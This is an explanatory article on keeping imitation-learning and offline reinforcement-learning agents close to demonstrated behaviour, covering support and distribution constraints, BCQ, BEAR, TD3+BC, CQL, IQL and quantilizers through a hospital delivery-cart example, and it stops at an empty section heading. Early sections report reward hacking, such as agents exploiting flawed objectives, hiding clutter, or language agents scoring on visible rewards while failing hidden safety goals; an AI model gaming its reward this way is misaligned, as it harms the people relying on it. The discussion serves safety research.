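# What an agent confined to demonstrated behaviour should do in unseen states

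## The problem of a state with no demonstration

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. A designer who worries about what an agent might do in pursuit of a goal can also use the recordings to keep its behaviour close to what a trusted person, the demonstrator, did. This works only in situations the recordings cover, and an agent in daily use eventually meets a situation nobody recorded. It must still choose what to do, and proposals range from stopping to working out what the demonstrator would have wanted.

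### A delivery cart and its hundred runs

Suppose a hospital wants a motorised cart to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards. At every junction, door and lift, the cart has to choose what to do next. The *state* is the cart's situation as far as its inputs describe it. These inputs are the camera image, the cart's position on the floor plan and the ward it is heading for. Anything they leave out, such as why a corridor is empty, is not part of the state. An *action* is one of the five things the cart can do next: drive on, turn left, turn right, back up or wait. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, usually written π(a|s).

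Before the cart drives itself, porters steer it by remote control through 100 deliveries of 20 decisions each. Each delivery is a *demonstration*, and together they give 2,000 pairs of a state and the action a porter took in it. One hundred demonstrations is a normal amount of data for a robot. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual training set for one popular type of robot controller at 50 to 200.

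Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sorts learning agents by the feedback they get. In reinforcement learning the feedback is a reward, a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible over time. In imitation learning it is the mismatch between what the agent does and what the demonstrator did. The simplest way to use that mismatch is *behaviour cloning*: ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the right answer. For N recorded pairs, training looks for the policy that minimises

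$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

which is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions the demonstrator really took. Suppose all 100 runs pass the junction outside the pharmacy, and the porters drove on in 90 of them and turned left in 10. If those 100 passes count as one state, the loss is lowest when the cart drives on with probability 0.9 and turns left with probability 0.1. The cart learns this without moving a wheel. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), counts that as both an advantage and a disadvantage of cloning, since an agent that never tries anything needs no risky trials but also learns nothing from its own.

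Then one afternoon a fire door that stood open during all 100 runs is shut across the corridor to the ward, and the camera shows a grey panel instead of a passage. None of the 2,000 pairs contains a shut fire door. A porter might wait or go round by the other lift, depending on whether the door shut for a drill or for a fire.

### Why hold an agent to demonstrations at all

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that the behaviour people want is often easy to describe but hard to write down as a reward. Suppose the hospital wants the cart to be quicker than the porters and scores it on minutes per delivery. The cart could improve its score by sitting in the lift between deliveries, so it never has to wait. The score is a good measure of nearly everything the hospital cares about, but it doesn't include the delay to a patient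 on a trolley who needs that lift.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the household example of a robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and so may hide things in the wrong cabinets. They also collected 26 cases from researchers' own work, many involving agents that exploited a flawed objective or evaded a constraint. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in frontier language models, which, with no training on the task, scored high on the reward they could observe but poorly on safety objectives hidden from them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that even a reward that rarely departs from the designer's real aims can lead to very bad outcomes, because the agent's choices steer it towards the cases where the two differ.

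A demonstrator's habits rule out many such exploits without anybody having to list them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which an agent scores well on an imperfect reward by leaving cars standing on an on-ramp indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so keeping the agent near human driving prevents this exploit, along with others the designer has not thought of. Similarly, no porter in 100 runs parked the cart in a lift. The porters can be slow or clumsy in other respects and still help, because Cohen and colleagues require only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes the designer fears.

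*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes this comparison in its definition of reward hacking. A policy hacks its reward if optimising the stand-in reward leaves it with less of the true reward than a reference policy earns. If the porters are the reference, an exact copy of them cannot hack its reward, but it also cannot do better than they do, which is the drawback of the whole approach. Dharna and colleagues recount how Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke a convention that players learn as children and helped it win a game against Lee Sedol. A program tightly confined to what human players do would probably not have played that move.

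### An unseen action is a different gap from an unseen state

Unseen actions and unseen states are easy to confuse, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines them separately. An unseen action is an action a with β(a|s) = 0 at a state s that is in the record, where β is the demonstrator's policy. An unseen state is one that the agent reaches with positive probability in use but that has probability zero in the record.

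At the pharmacy junction the porters never turned right, into the isolation ward. This absence is evidence that they rarely or never do. If they turned right on one pass in 20, and the passes were independent, the chance of 100 passes without a right turn would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. So a constraint can reasonably rule out the right turn. This will sometimes be a mistake. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) points out that a clone will not play an action missing from its sample, even if the demonstrator occasionally takes it.

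The demonstrations include no passes in front of the shut fire door, so the count of right turns there is also zero, as is the count of every other action, including waiting. A rule such as "do only what the porters do here" then forbids either every action or none, depending on how the programmer handled states with no demonstrations.

Many systems never run into that empty set because they use a *base policy* instead of consulting the record directly. The base policy is usually a model that has learned to predict the demonstrator, and it gives five probabilities for the fire door just as it does for the junction. The agent then stays close to a guess about what the porters would do. This is a serious weakness. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for one common type of constraint and predictor, it can leave the agent with very little restraint in novel situations.

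*Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) counts any state missing from the training data as unseen. That is too strict for an agent with a camera, since hardly any two images match pixel for pixel. Even in its far simpler virtual playroom, DeepMind's group treats novel observations as inevitable. A more workable definition is that a state is unseen if no demonstration contains it or resembles it closely enough to guide the choice. By this definition, the shut door makes a state unseen and a new poster on the corridor wall doesn't, though the poster may change more pixels.

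Mao and colleagues list three routes into unseen states. The cart can take an action the porters never took, chance can put it there, as when the lift opens on the wrong floor, or something outside can interfere, as when somebody shuts a door. Each small mistake the cart makes can also carry it further from anything the porters did. The mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is usually called *covariate shift*, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists it among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. A low error on recorded states is therefore weak evidence of safety. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, success in operation depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the agent meets.

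Research has focused mostly on unseen actions rather than unseen states. Mao and colleagues called the problem of unseen states underexplored in 2024, and *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes conservative methods as rarely training for such states explicitly, which may make their behaviour brittle.

### The agent acts anyway

A cloned policy has no built-in way to withhold an action. The cart's network turns any image into five action probabilities that add up to one, and the motors carry out whichever action is selected.

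Nothing in the training determined those five numbers. No term of the loss contains the shut door, so two policies could agree on all 2,000 pairs, have the same loss, and do opposite things in front of it. If the policy were a table with one row per state, the row for the door would be blank, and Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that a learner in this position can only choose an action arbitrarily. A neural network fills in the row by extrapolating from the others. DeepMind's group calls the right response to an unseen observation "nominally undefined", and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that standard training gives no guarantee about errors on such inputs.

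The extrapolation does follow some patterns. A network with few inputs and an unbounded output tends to continue in roughly the straight line it was following at the edge of its data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted a small network to the curve x² between −3 and 3. At x = 200, the network returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. A cart that computed its speed from a single distance reading might go wrong in this way.

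As inputs grow stranger, the outputs of networks that take in images or text often drift towards a constant instead. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in tests on eight datasets, reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant was close to the best single guess a model could make without looking at the input. They explain that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, until its fixed internal offsets dominate the result. The pattern has exceptions, such as images altered on purpose to fool the network. For the cart, the best guess without looking is how often each action occurs in the record. If 1,400 of the 2,000 decisions were "drive on", a cart that drifts all the way to this constant drives on with probability 0.7, even at a shut door. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than a runaway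 line, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion.

Robot controllers can also repeat movements from their training. He and colleagues trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, then moved the cup to new places, added distracting objects and finally showed the controller pictures of a cat and a dog. Each time it reproduced one of its training movements almost exactly. This may be compatible with the drift towards a constant, because a controller that ignores its input and picks at random from the movements it knows will also produce a known movement. However, He and colleagues saw it favour one or two movements, and random picks would have been more widely spread. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene in *LIBERO-PRO*, a robustness test for robot models, and the robot reached out and closed its gripper on the air where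 the bottle usually stood.

A failure in an unseen state can look competent. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 381 trials of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on altered tasks. The robot carried out a familiar behaviour in 69% of the trials, and in 27% it did, or nearly did, what the altered task required. Only 4% ended in incoherent motion. The robot was still responding to what it saw when it failed. When Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and then shifted them, it tracked the wrong object to its new position. A supervisor who steps in only when the movement looks erratic would miss most failures of this sort.

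More varied demonstrations help. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) generated about 130,000 training runs by rearranging the objects, rooms and wording in human demonstrations. Its model scored 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, against 0.53 for the best earlier published model of its kind. Part of that lead comes from which instruction the older model received during scoring. On changed tasks, the public leaderboard gives the older model 0.01, but it scores 0.26 when both models get their instructions from the same source. The new model scores 0.52 under those conditions, which is still a large improvement. It did worst, however, on objects with a changed appearance, and appearance was the one thing that had not been varied in the training data. The hospital could likewise record runs with the fire doors shut, which would solve the problem of this door but not of a flooded corridor.

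### What the cart's designer has to decide

The designer first has to choose how to keep the cart close to the porters' behaviour. The designer could train a reward-seeking policy that stays within the recorded data, have the cart draw at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a porter might do, or penalise the cart for its distance from a base policy. In each case, the designer needs to know how much of the hospital the 100 runs cover, and the cart needs a test that responds to the shut door but not to the new poster. When the test detects an unfamiliar state, the cart can stop, take a default action, return to a corridor it knows, or call a porter and ask. It can also extrapolate from the demonstrations by treating the door like a similar obstacle, inferring what the porters were trying to achieve, or using reasons they gave for their choices. These fallbacks can conflict. For example,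 a cart that stops in front of a fire door may block an escape route. The designer therefore also has to put the fallbacks in order and test the whole system before the wards depend on it.

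## Keeping a reward-seeking policy inside recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy to seek reward using only a fixed record of past behaviour. In principle, the cart could become faster than the porters without any trial runs in the corridors. The record has to contain rewards as well as states and actions, so suppose the hospital gives each of the 2,000 recorded decisions a reward of minus one for every minute it took. A learner trained on this record tends to prefer actions the porters never took, because nothing in the record shows how badly they would turn out.

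### How a wrong guess spreads

Most methods learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Each entry in the record gives a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training adjusts Q to reduce

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2.$$

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms form a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The maximum runs over all five of the cart's actions, whether or not a porter ever took them in s′. But training corrects Q only at state-action pairs in the record.

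Suppose the ward is eight minutes from the pharmacy junction by driving on and four by turning left, so the correct values are −8 and −4. No porter turned right, so no recorded data corrects the network's estimate for that action, which happens to be −1. The pharmacy door is one minute before the junction. With γ = 1, the target for driving on from the door is −1 + max(−8, −4, −1) = −2, three minutes better than the correct value of −5. As training continues, the overestimate spreads to the states that lead to the door. At the junction, the trained cart turns right into the isolation ward because that action has the highest estimated value.

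Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). The network's estimates can be too low or too high, but taking the maximum selects the high ones. An agent that learns by trial would turn right once, get a poor reward and correct its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two copies of the algorithm learned from the same data at the same time, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other copy did much worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the learner soon moved to actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) found in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*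 that adding more expert data did not fix this. Ordinary algorithms often did well on data from a random policy, which leaves few actions untried. They therefore have more trouble learning from a careful demonstrator, the kind a safety-minded designer wants.

### Matching habits or matching range

The remedies all keep the policy near the record, but they differ in what they count as near. A *distribution constraint* keeps the agent's action probabilities close to the demonstrator's. A *support constraint* only rules out actions that the demonstrator takes with negligible probability:

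$$\beta(a \mid s) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) = 0,$$

with β for the demonstrator's policy, as before, and ε for a threshold that the designer picks.

At the pharmacy junction, the porters drove on in 90 passes and turned left, the quicker way, in 10. An exact copy of them takes 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 minutes on average. If a distribution constraint lets at most 20 percentage points of probability shift between actions, the cart can turn left 30% of the time, which lowers the average to 6.8 minutes. Under a support constraint with ε = 0.05, it can turn left every time and arrive in four minutes.

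Loosening the distribution constraint is a poor way to close this gap. To let the cart always turn left, the designer would have to allow a shift of 90 percentage points, which would also let it turn right 90% of the time. A limit on KL divergence, the average log ratio between the two policies' probabilities, excludes any action to which the porters' policy gives a probability of exactly zero, but every departure from the porters' frequencies still counts toward the limit.

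Kumar, Fu and colleagues give the extreme case of a demonstrator who acts almost at random. A policy that matches the demonstrator's action frequencies will also act almost at random, even if the record contains enough information to learn a good policy. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound. If the policy moves at most a share d of the demonstrator's action probability in any state, its return can exceed the demonstrator's by no more than 2R·d/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward for one step. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and non-negative rewards, it rules nothing out once d reaches 5%, because the permitted gain is then as large as the highest possible return.

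*DexDICE* (2026) compares the two kinds of constraint using one set of safe demonstrations and another of high-performing ones. The problems were small enough to solve exactly, and results were averaged over 50 random seeds. Under the distribution constraint, the policy copied the safe demonstrator's poor habits, which limited its return even when the high-performing demonstrations were good. The support constraint allowed high returns within the safe regions.

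That result depends on the safe demonstrator's actions being safe at any frequency, which may not be true of the porters' actions. Perhaps they turn left only when they know that the operating theatres along that corridor are quiet, which the cart's camera doesn't show. The support constraint would then let the agent turn left every time, even when the theatres aren't quiet. If the reward is flawed, the constraint also lets the agent repeat any rare recorded action that exploits the flaw. Offline methods constrain the policy mainly to keep the value estimates accurate, which doesn't protect against a flawed reward.

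### Five methods

Researchers developed the five best-known methods between 2018 and 2021, and later work still builds on them or compares itself with them.

BCQ, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, restricts the candidates. A generative model G learns to produce actions like those in the record. The agent draws n candidates from it, adjusts each by a small learned amount ξ of at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest value:

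$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi_i} Q(s, a_i + \xi_i), \qquad a_i \sim G(s),\; i = 1,\dots,n.$$

BCQ is close to behaviour cloning with one candidate action and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary value maximisation with unlimited candidates and adjustments. It matched or beat the demonstrator on every task in the original tests, including one where the demonstrator chose actions at random 30% of the time. The number of candidates strongly affects whether BCQ considers rare actions. With ten candidates, an action with probability 10% appears about 65% of the time, but one with probability 1% appears only about 10% of the time. This may be why Mao, Qu and colleagues class BCQ as a support constraint while Kumar, Fu and colleagues treat it as an implicit distribution constraint. Kumar, Fu and colleagues also found that BCQ often scored about the same as cloning on mediocre data.

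Kumar, Fu and colleagues designed BEAR to match the support alone. It trains several value functions and raises the lowest of their estimates, subject to a limit on the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the policy's actions and the recorded ones:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_j Q_j(s,a)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MMD}(\beta, \pi)\big] \le 0.05.$$

MMD measures how different two sets of samples are by comparing similarities within each set with similarities between them. With only a few samples, it is barely sensitive to how often each action occurs, so it works roughly as a test of support. Four samples did slightly better than ten. Replacing MMD with KL divergence worked well on some data, such as an optimal demonstrator's, but did worse on mediocre data, as the junction example would suggest. The link between MMD and support rests on numerical simulations,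 and Kumar, Fu and colleagues left a theoretically robust method to future research.

TD3+BC comes from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds an imitation term to an existing algorithm called TD3, whose policy outputs a single action for each state:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big].$$

The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so the balance does not depend on the units of reward. Training took 39 minutes, compared with more than four hours for the published code of CQL, another of the five methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline. The imitation term in TD3+BC has a weakness when demonstrators disagree. Suppose the cart steers with a number from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and 90 porters went straight while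 10 turned hard left. The squared term is smallest at the average, −0.1, which no porter chose and which might take the cart into the corner between the corridors.

CQL, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the value function instead of restricting the policy directly. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{ordinary squared error}).$$

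The bracketed term lowers the estimated values of actions the policy currently favours and raises those of recorded actions. If α is large enough, the policy's estimated value at recorded states will, with high probability, not exceed its true value. The estimate for an individual action can still be too high.

The penalty also falls on rare good actions. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the gap between estimated and true value, without approximation error, is a chi-squared divergence from the demonstrator, which makes CQL a form of distribution matching. If we treat the pharmacy junction as a single decision, the penalty is α × (1/0.1 − 1) = 9α for always turning left and about 0.11α for always driving on. Once α exceeds roughly 0.45, the four-minute route looks worse than the eight-minute one. The same paper shows that CQL performs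 worse as the share of random data in the record rises.

IQL avoids the guess altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a second function V(s) to estimate the value of the best recorded actions in each state, then use it in place of the maximum in the target. The loss for V is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

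At τ = 0.5, the solution is an ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, the solution approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. For the junction, τ = 0.5 gives −7.6, τ = 0.9 gives −6 and τ = 0.99 gives about −4.3. None of these values depends on the unrecorded right turn.

IQL then trains a policy by cloning the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(b(Q − V)), where a larger b favours better actions more strongly. With b = 1, the cart turns left about 86% of the time. Cloning keeps some of the porters' preference for driving on; if both actions were equally common in the record, the figure would be 98%. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a 2023 method, InAC, that removes this preference by dividing by the demonstrator's probability of each action, which it has to estimate. Some versions of IQL replace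 the cloning step. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives as an alternative an objective like that of TD3+BC, which goes back to evaluating the policy's own actions, whether or not they were recorded.

### Deciding what counts as rare

To apply the support constraint, a designer has to know every action the demonstrator might take, but the record contains only a sample of the demonstrator's behaviour. If the porters take an action once in 100 passes on average, there is a 37% chance that a record of 100 passes won't include it. An action that appears only once may also be a mistake, such as a porter's thumb slipping on the remote control.

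A neural network that estimates β usually ends in a softmax layer, which gives every action a positive probability, so the rule "allow anything with probability above zero" would allow everything. Practical versions therefore need the threshold ε. At ε = 0.05, the cart loses any good action that the porters take 4% of the time, while at ε = 0.001 it may be allowed actions that are supported only by an error in the network. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a fixed penalty below the threshold and none above it, so a small error in an estimate near ε can switch the constraint on or off.

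Mao, Qu and colleagues avoid modelling the demonstrator by allowing any action within a set distance of a recorded one. They prove that these neighbourhoods approximate the support given enough data, but in their bound, halving the distance multiplies the amount needed by at least 2 to the power of the number of action dimensions, or 128 for a robot arm with seven joints. The theorem also concerns many actions recorded in the same state, while a camera rarely records the same image twice. Their full method allows larger departures from poor recorded actions than from good ones. This gives the learner room to improve on bad data, but a designer worried about safety may not want the cart to have the most freedom where the porters did worst.

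More recent methods build the support into the policy. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder that turns a state and a vector of random numbers into an action resembling the demonstrator's. The reward-seeking policy then chooses only the vector. If the decoder is accurate, every choice gives an action within the support, though the policy can freely change how often each action occurs. Zhang and colleagues think KL constraints may be too restrictive and MMD, the measure BEAR relies on, may be too loose.

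They also found that staying within the support does not make the value function reliable. In a simple navigation test, a support-constrained agent settled on a false peak in Q and got stuck against a wall. Rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied got it past the wall. Using the same settings throughout, the resulting method did best overall of the methods they compared on 40 tasks. But it cannot correct a poor decoder, which may still produce actions the demonstrator would not take.

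### What the benchmarks show

D4RL is a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. In the locomotion tasks, a robot must run or hop. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must get through a maze, and the data for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete runs. The averages below come from the totals reported by Kostrikov and colleagues.

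| Method | Locomotion, 9 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cloning all runs | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| Cloning the best 10% of runs | 74.0 | 22.4 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |

On locomotion tasks, cloning only the best 10% of the runs achieves most of the gain that reward-seeking methods make over cloning all of them. A designer with some good demonstrations should try this first. In the mazes, however, the agent has to join good parts of different runs. The cart would face the same task if one porter knew the quickest way to the lift and another knew the quickest way from it. On the two datasets from the largest maze, cloning scored 0, TD3+BC at most 0.2, CQL about 15, and IQL 40 and 48.

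Small differences in these tables mean little. Kostrikov and colleagues report CQL scoring two points above TD3+BC on locomotion, while Fujimoto and Gu report it scoring 14 points below on an overlapping set of tasks. Fujimoto and Gu reran CQL from its published code and got lower scores than its inventors had reported. BEAR beat cloning on mediocre data in its own paper, but it scored 0 on all three simulated kitchen tasks listed by Kostrikov and colleagues, where cloning averaged about 52. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the offline methods of the time failed to beat the demonstrator when a single policy supplied all the data.

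The benchmarks also score each policy on the reward it was trained to seek, so they cannot show whether a constraint stops the agent from exploiting a flawed reward. Average scores hide bad runs. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy ten times. For every offline method, the worst run was often far below the average, which was not true of policies trained by trial and error. TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, so random choices by the policy cannot explain its bad runs. Fujimoto and Gu hypothesise that offline policies generalise poorly to states missing from the recorded data.

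### In front of the shut fire door

Every objective above averages over recorded states. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues point out that training never evaluates Q in an unseen state, although the finished policy may well enter one. Theoretical guarantees are limited in the same way because they depend on how well the data cover the states and actions a policy uses, as Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

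At the shut door, TD3+BC and IQL no longer use Q to choose actions. Their policy networks extrapolate, just as a clone's does. BCQ and BEAR still use Q. BCQ's generative model proposes candidate actions for a state absent from its training data, and the cart takes the one with the highest Q-value, although Q was not trained on that state either. BEAR samples several actions from its policy and also carries out the one with the highest Q-value. Both can therefore repeat the original mistake of selecting an overestimated action, this time while the cart is moving. A decoder like LASER's has no recorded actions to imitate at the door, so it cannot guarantee that the cart's actions there stay within the support of the data.

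CQL lowers the values of unrecorded actions only in recorded states. In *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) argue that it overestimates values in slightly disturbed states, which can carry the agent further from the record. The earlier work by Mao and colleagues on unseen states gives some evidence of this drift. They collected 50,000 states each from policies trained with CQL and TD3+BC to control a simulated running robot. Both policies entered states outside the record, some with extremely low value. When they disturbed actions during testing, both methods lost more performance than one that trains the policy to return to recorded states.

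A stricter setting does not fix this. Raising α in CQL or ε in a support constraint changes how training constrains the network at the pharmacy junction, but adds no constraint at the fire door. The network's output at the fire door may still change, because the same weights serve both places, but nothing in training pushes it towards what a porter would do.

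## Sampling from the best fraction of demonstrated actions

Offline methods give little protection against a reward that leaves something out. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the *quantilizer* to address this problem. A quantilizer ranks the actions a demonstrator might take by their score, then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q instead of taking the top one. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

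### How the draw works

A quantilizer needs a base policy π₀, a score U and a fraction q. It sorts the options from best to worst by U and goes down the list until the options so far have a combined probability of q under π₀. It then draws one of these, keeping their relative probabilities. Each option x that falls wholly inside the top fraction gets

$$\pi_q(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)}{q},$$

an option that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, and everything below gets zero.

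At the pharmacy junction, the porters drove on in 90% of passes, which took eight minutes, and turned left in 10%, which took four. With q = 0.2, left turns make up half of the best 20% of passes, so the cart turns left half the time and averages six minutes, compared with the porters' average of 7.6. With q = 0.1 it always turns left, and with q = 1 it copies the porters. It never turns right if the base policy gives that action a probability of exactly zero, because zero divided by q is still zero.

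### The guarantee

Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. It can be a cost the designer has never thought of. No option is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_x \pi_q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{\pi_0(x)}{q}\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

Suppose each option is a plan for a whole delivery, with a cost of 1 if the plan causes an accident and 0 otherwise. If the base policy causes an accident in one plan in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one in at most one plan in 1,000, and with q = 0.01 in at most one in 100. The accident rate reaches these limits when every accident-causing plan scores well enough to fall in the top fraction. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always picks the best-scoring plan, even if that plan causes an accident every time.

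The random draw matters because the plan at the 95th percentile may have had only a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy. Always taking that plan would make it a million times as likely.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee has to hold for a cost that falls on one option alone, which means that no option can have a probability above π₀(x)/q. Under that cap, the highest expected score comes from giving the best option its full allowance, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one. The result is the quantilizer. (A KL penalty, its commoner relative, limits only the average log ratio, so a few options can grow by much more.)

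A designer can get the same cap without computing any probabilities by having the cart draw ten plans from the base policy and carry out the best. The cart can choose a plan only if it is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten times the plan's base probability. By Taylor's result, the expected score can't be higher than that of an exact quantilizer with q = 0.1.

The guarantee is only as useful as the designer's knowledge of the base policy. A hundred deliveries without an accident rule out, at 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 3%, so the guarantee would limit the agent's accident rate only to ten times that, or about 30%. The hospital would need about 30,000 accident-free deliveries to support the figure of one accident in 10,000.

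### Quantilize the plan, not each step

If the cart quantilizes each of the 20 decisions in a delivery separately, the factors multiply. With q = 0.1, each action can become ten times as likely, so a sequence of 20 can become 10²⁰ times as likely. Multiplying an accident rate of one in 10,000 by that factor gives a bound far above 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

The factor can get that large. Suppose that at each decision the porters take the quickest option one time in ten, independently, and that the brakes overheat only if the cart takes the quickest option 20 times in a row. The porters would overheat the brakes once in 10²⁰ deliveries. A cart that quantilizes each decision would overheat them on every delivery, while a cart that quantilizes whole plans would do so at most once in 10¹⁹ deliveries.

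The designer could keep the separate decisions and raise q instead. To keep the overall factor at ten, each decision would need q = 0.1^(1/20), or about 0.89. At the pharmacy junction, this raises the probability of the left turn from 10% to about 11% and saves three seconds.

Making decisions separately is harmless in the special case where the total cost is a sum of one cost per decision and no decision changes the situations that follow. Each cost is then multiplied by at most 1/q, and so is the total. This doesn't apply to the cart, because every turn changes where it is next. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

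So the cart should make one draw over whole plans. This is hard because a plan has to cover what the cart will do when something unexpected happens. If a lift breaks down halfway and the cart draws a fresh plan from the best tenth, it has selected twice, and the factor can reach 100. To keep the factor at ten, it would have to finish the delivery by sampling from the whole base policy.

The guarantee also applies per delivery. At 50 deliveries a day, the base policy has an accident about every 200 days, and the quantilizer might have one every 20 days. For harms that depend on a pattern across several deliveries, the factors again multiply together.

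### When imitation or maximising does better

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Carey splits an option's true performance into the score U and a part I that the score leaves out. The demonstrator may be imperfect, but Carey assumes that I averages at least −k over the demonstrator's behaviour. A strategy's guarantee is its expected performance under the worst I that meets this condition. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how far the score can overstate or understate true performance.

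| Limits on the hidden part | Best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above zero, but possibly very negative | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's score − k/q |
| Never below −c, but possibly very positive | Imitating or maximising | Demonstrator's score − k, or highest score − c |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | Demonstrator's score − k |

The first row describes a score that can overrate a plan but never underrate it. If the pharmacy junction is the whole plan and the porters' hidden costs average 0.2 minutes per delivery, imitation guarantees a total of 7.8 minutes, including hidden costs. Quantilizing with q = 0.2 guarantees 6 + 1 = 7 minutes, and q = 0.1 guarantees 4 + 2 = 6. The best q here is 0.1. Lowering it to 0.05 makes the cart no faster, because it already turns left every time, but raises the possible hidden cost to four minutes and the guaranteed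 total to eight.

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset large hidden costs in the demonstrator's average. Suppose half of the porters' plans delay a patient by ten minutes and the other half save a patient ten minutes, perhaps because the porter stops to hold a door, so the average hidden effect is zero. Holding doors is slow, so a quantilizer that ranks plans by speed could keep the harmful half and drop the helpful half. If the hidden benefit of a plan can be as large as c, Carey's guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is nine times c at q = 0.1.

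 Benefits that the hospital can name, such as holding doors, can go into the score directly. Unnamed ones remain exposed.

Carey also proves that a strategy has no guarantee if it gives any probability to an action the demonstrator never takes, since the hidden cost of that action could be unlimited. This counts against methods that pick the single action with the best mix of score and resemblance to the demonstrations, because when actions vary continuously, like a steering angle, the demonstrator's probability of any exact action is zero. The result therefore applies to TD3+BC, which outputs one action per state.

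### Two sets of experiments

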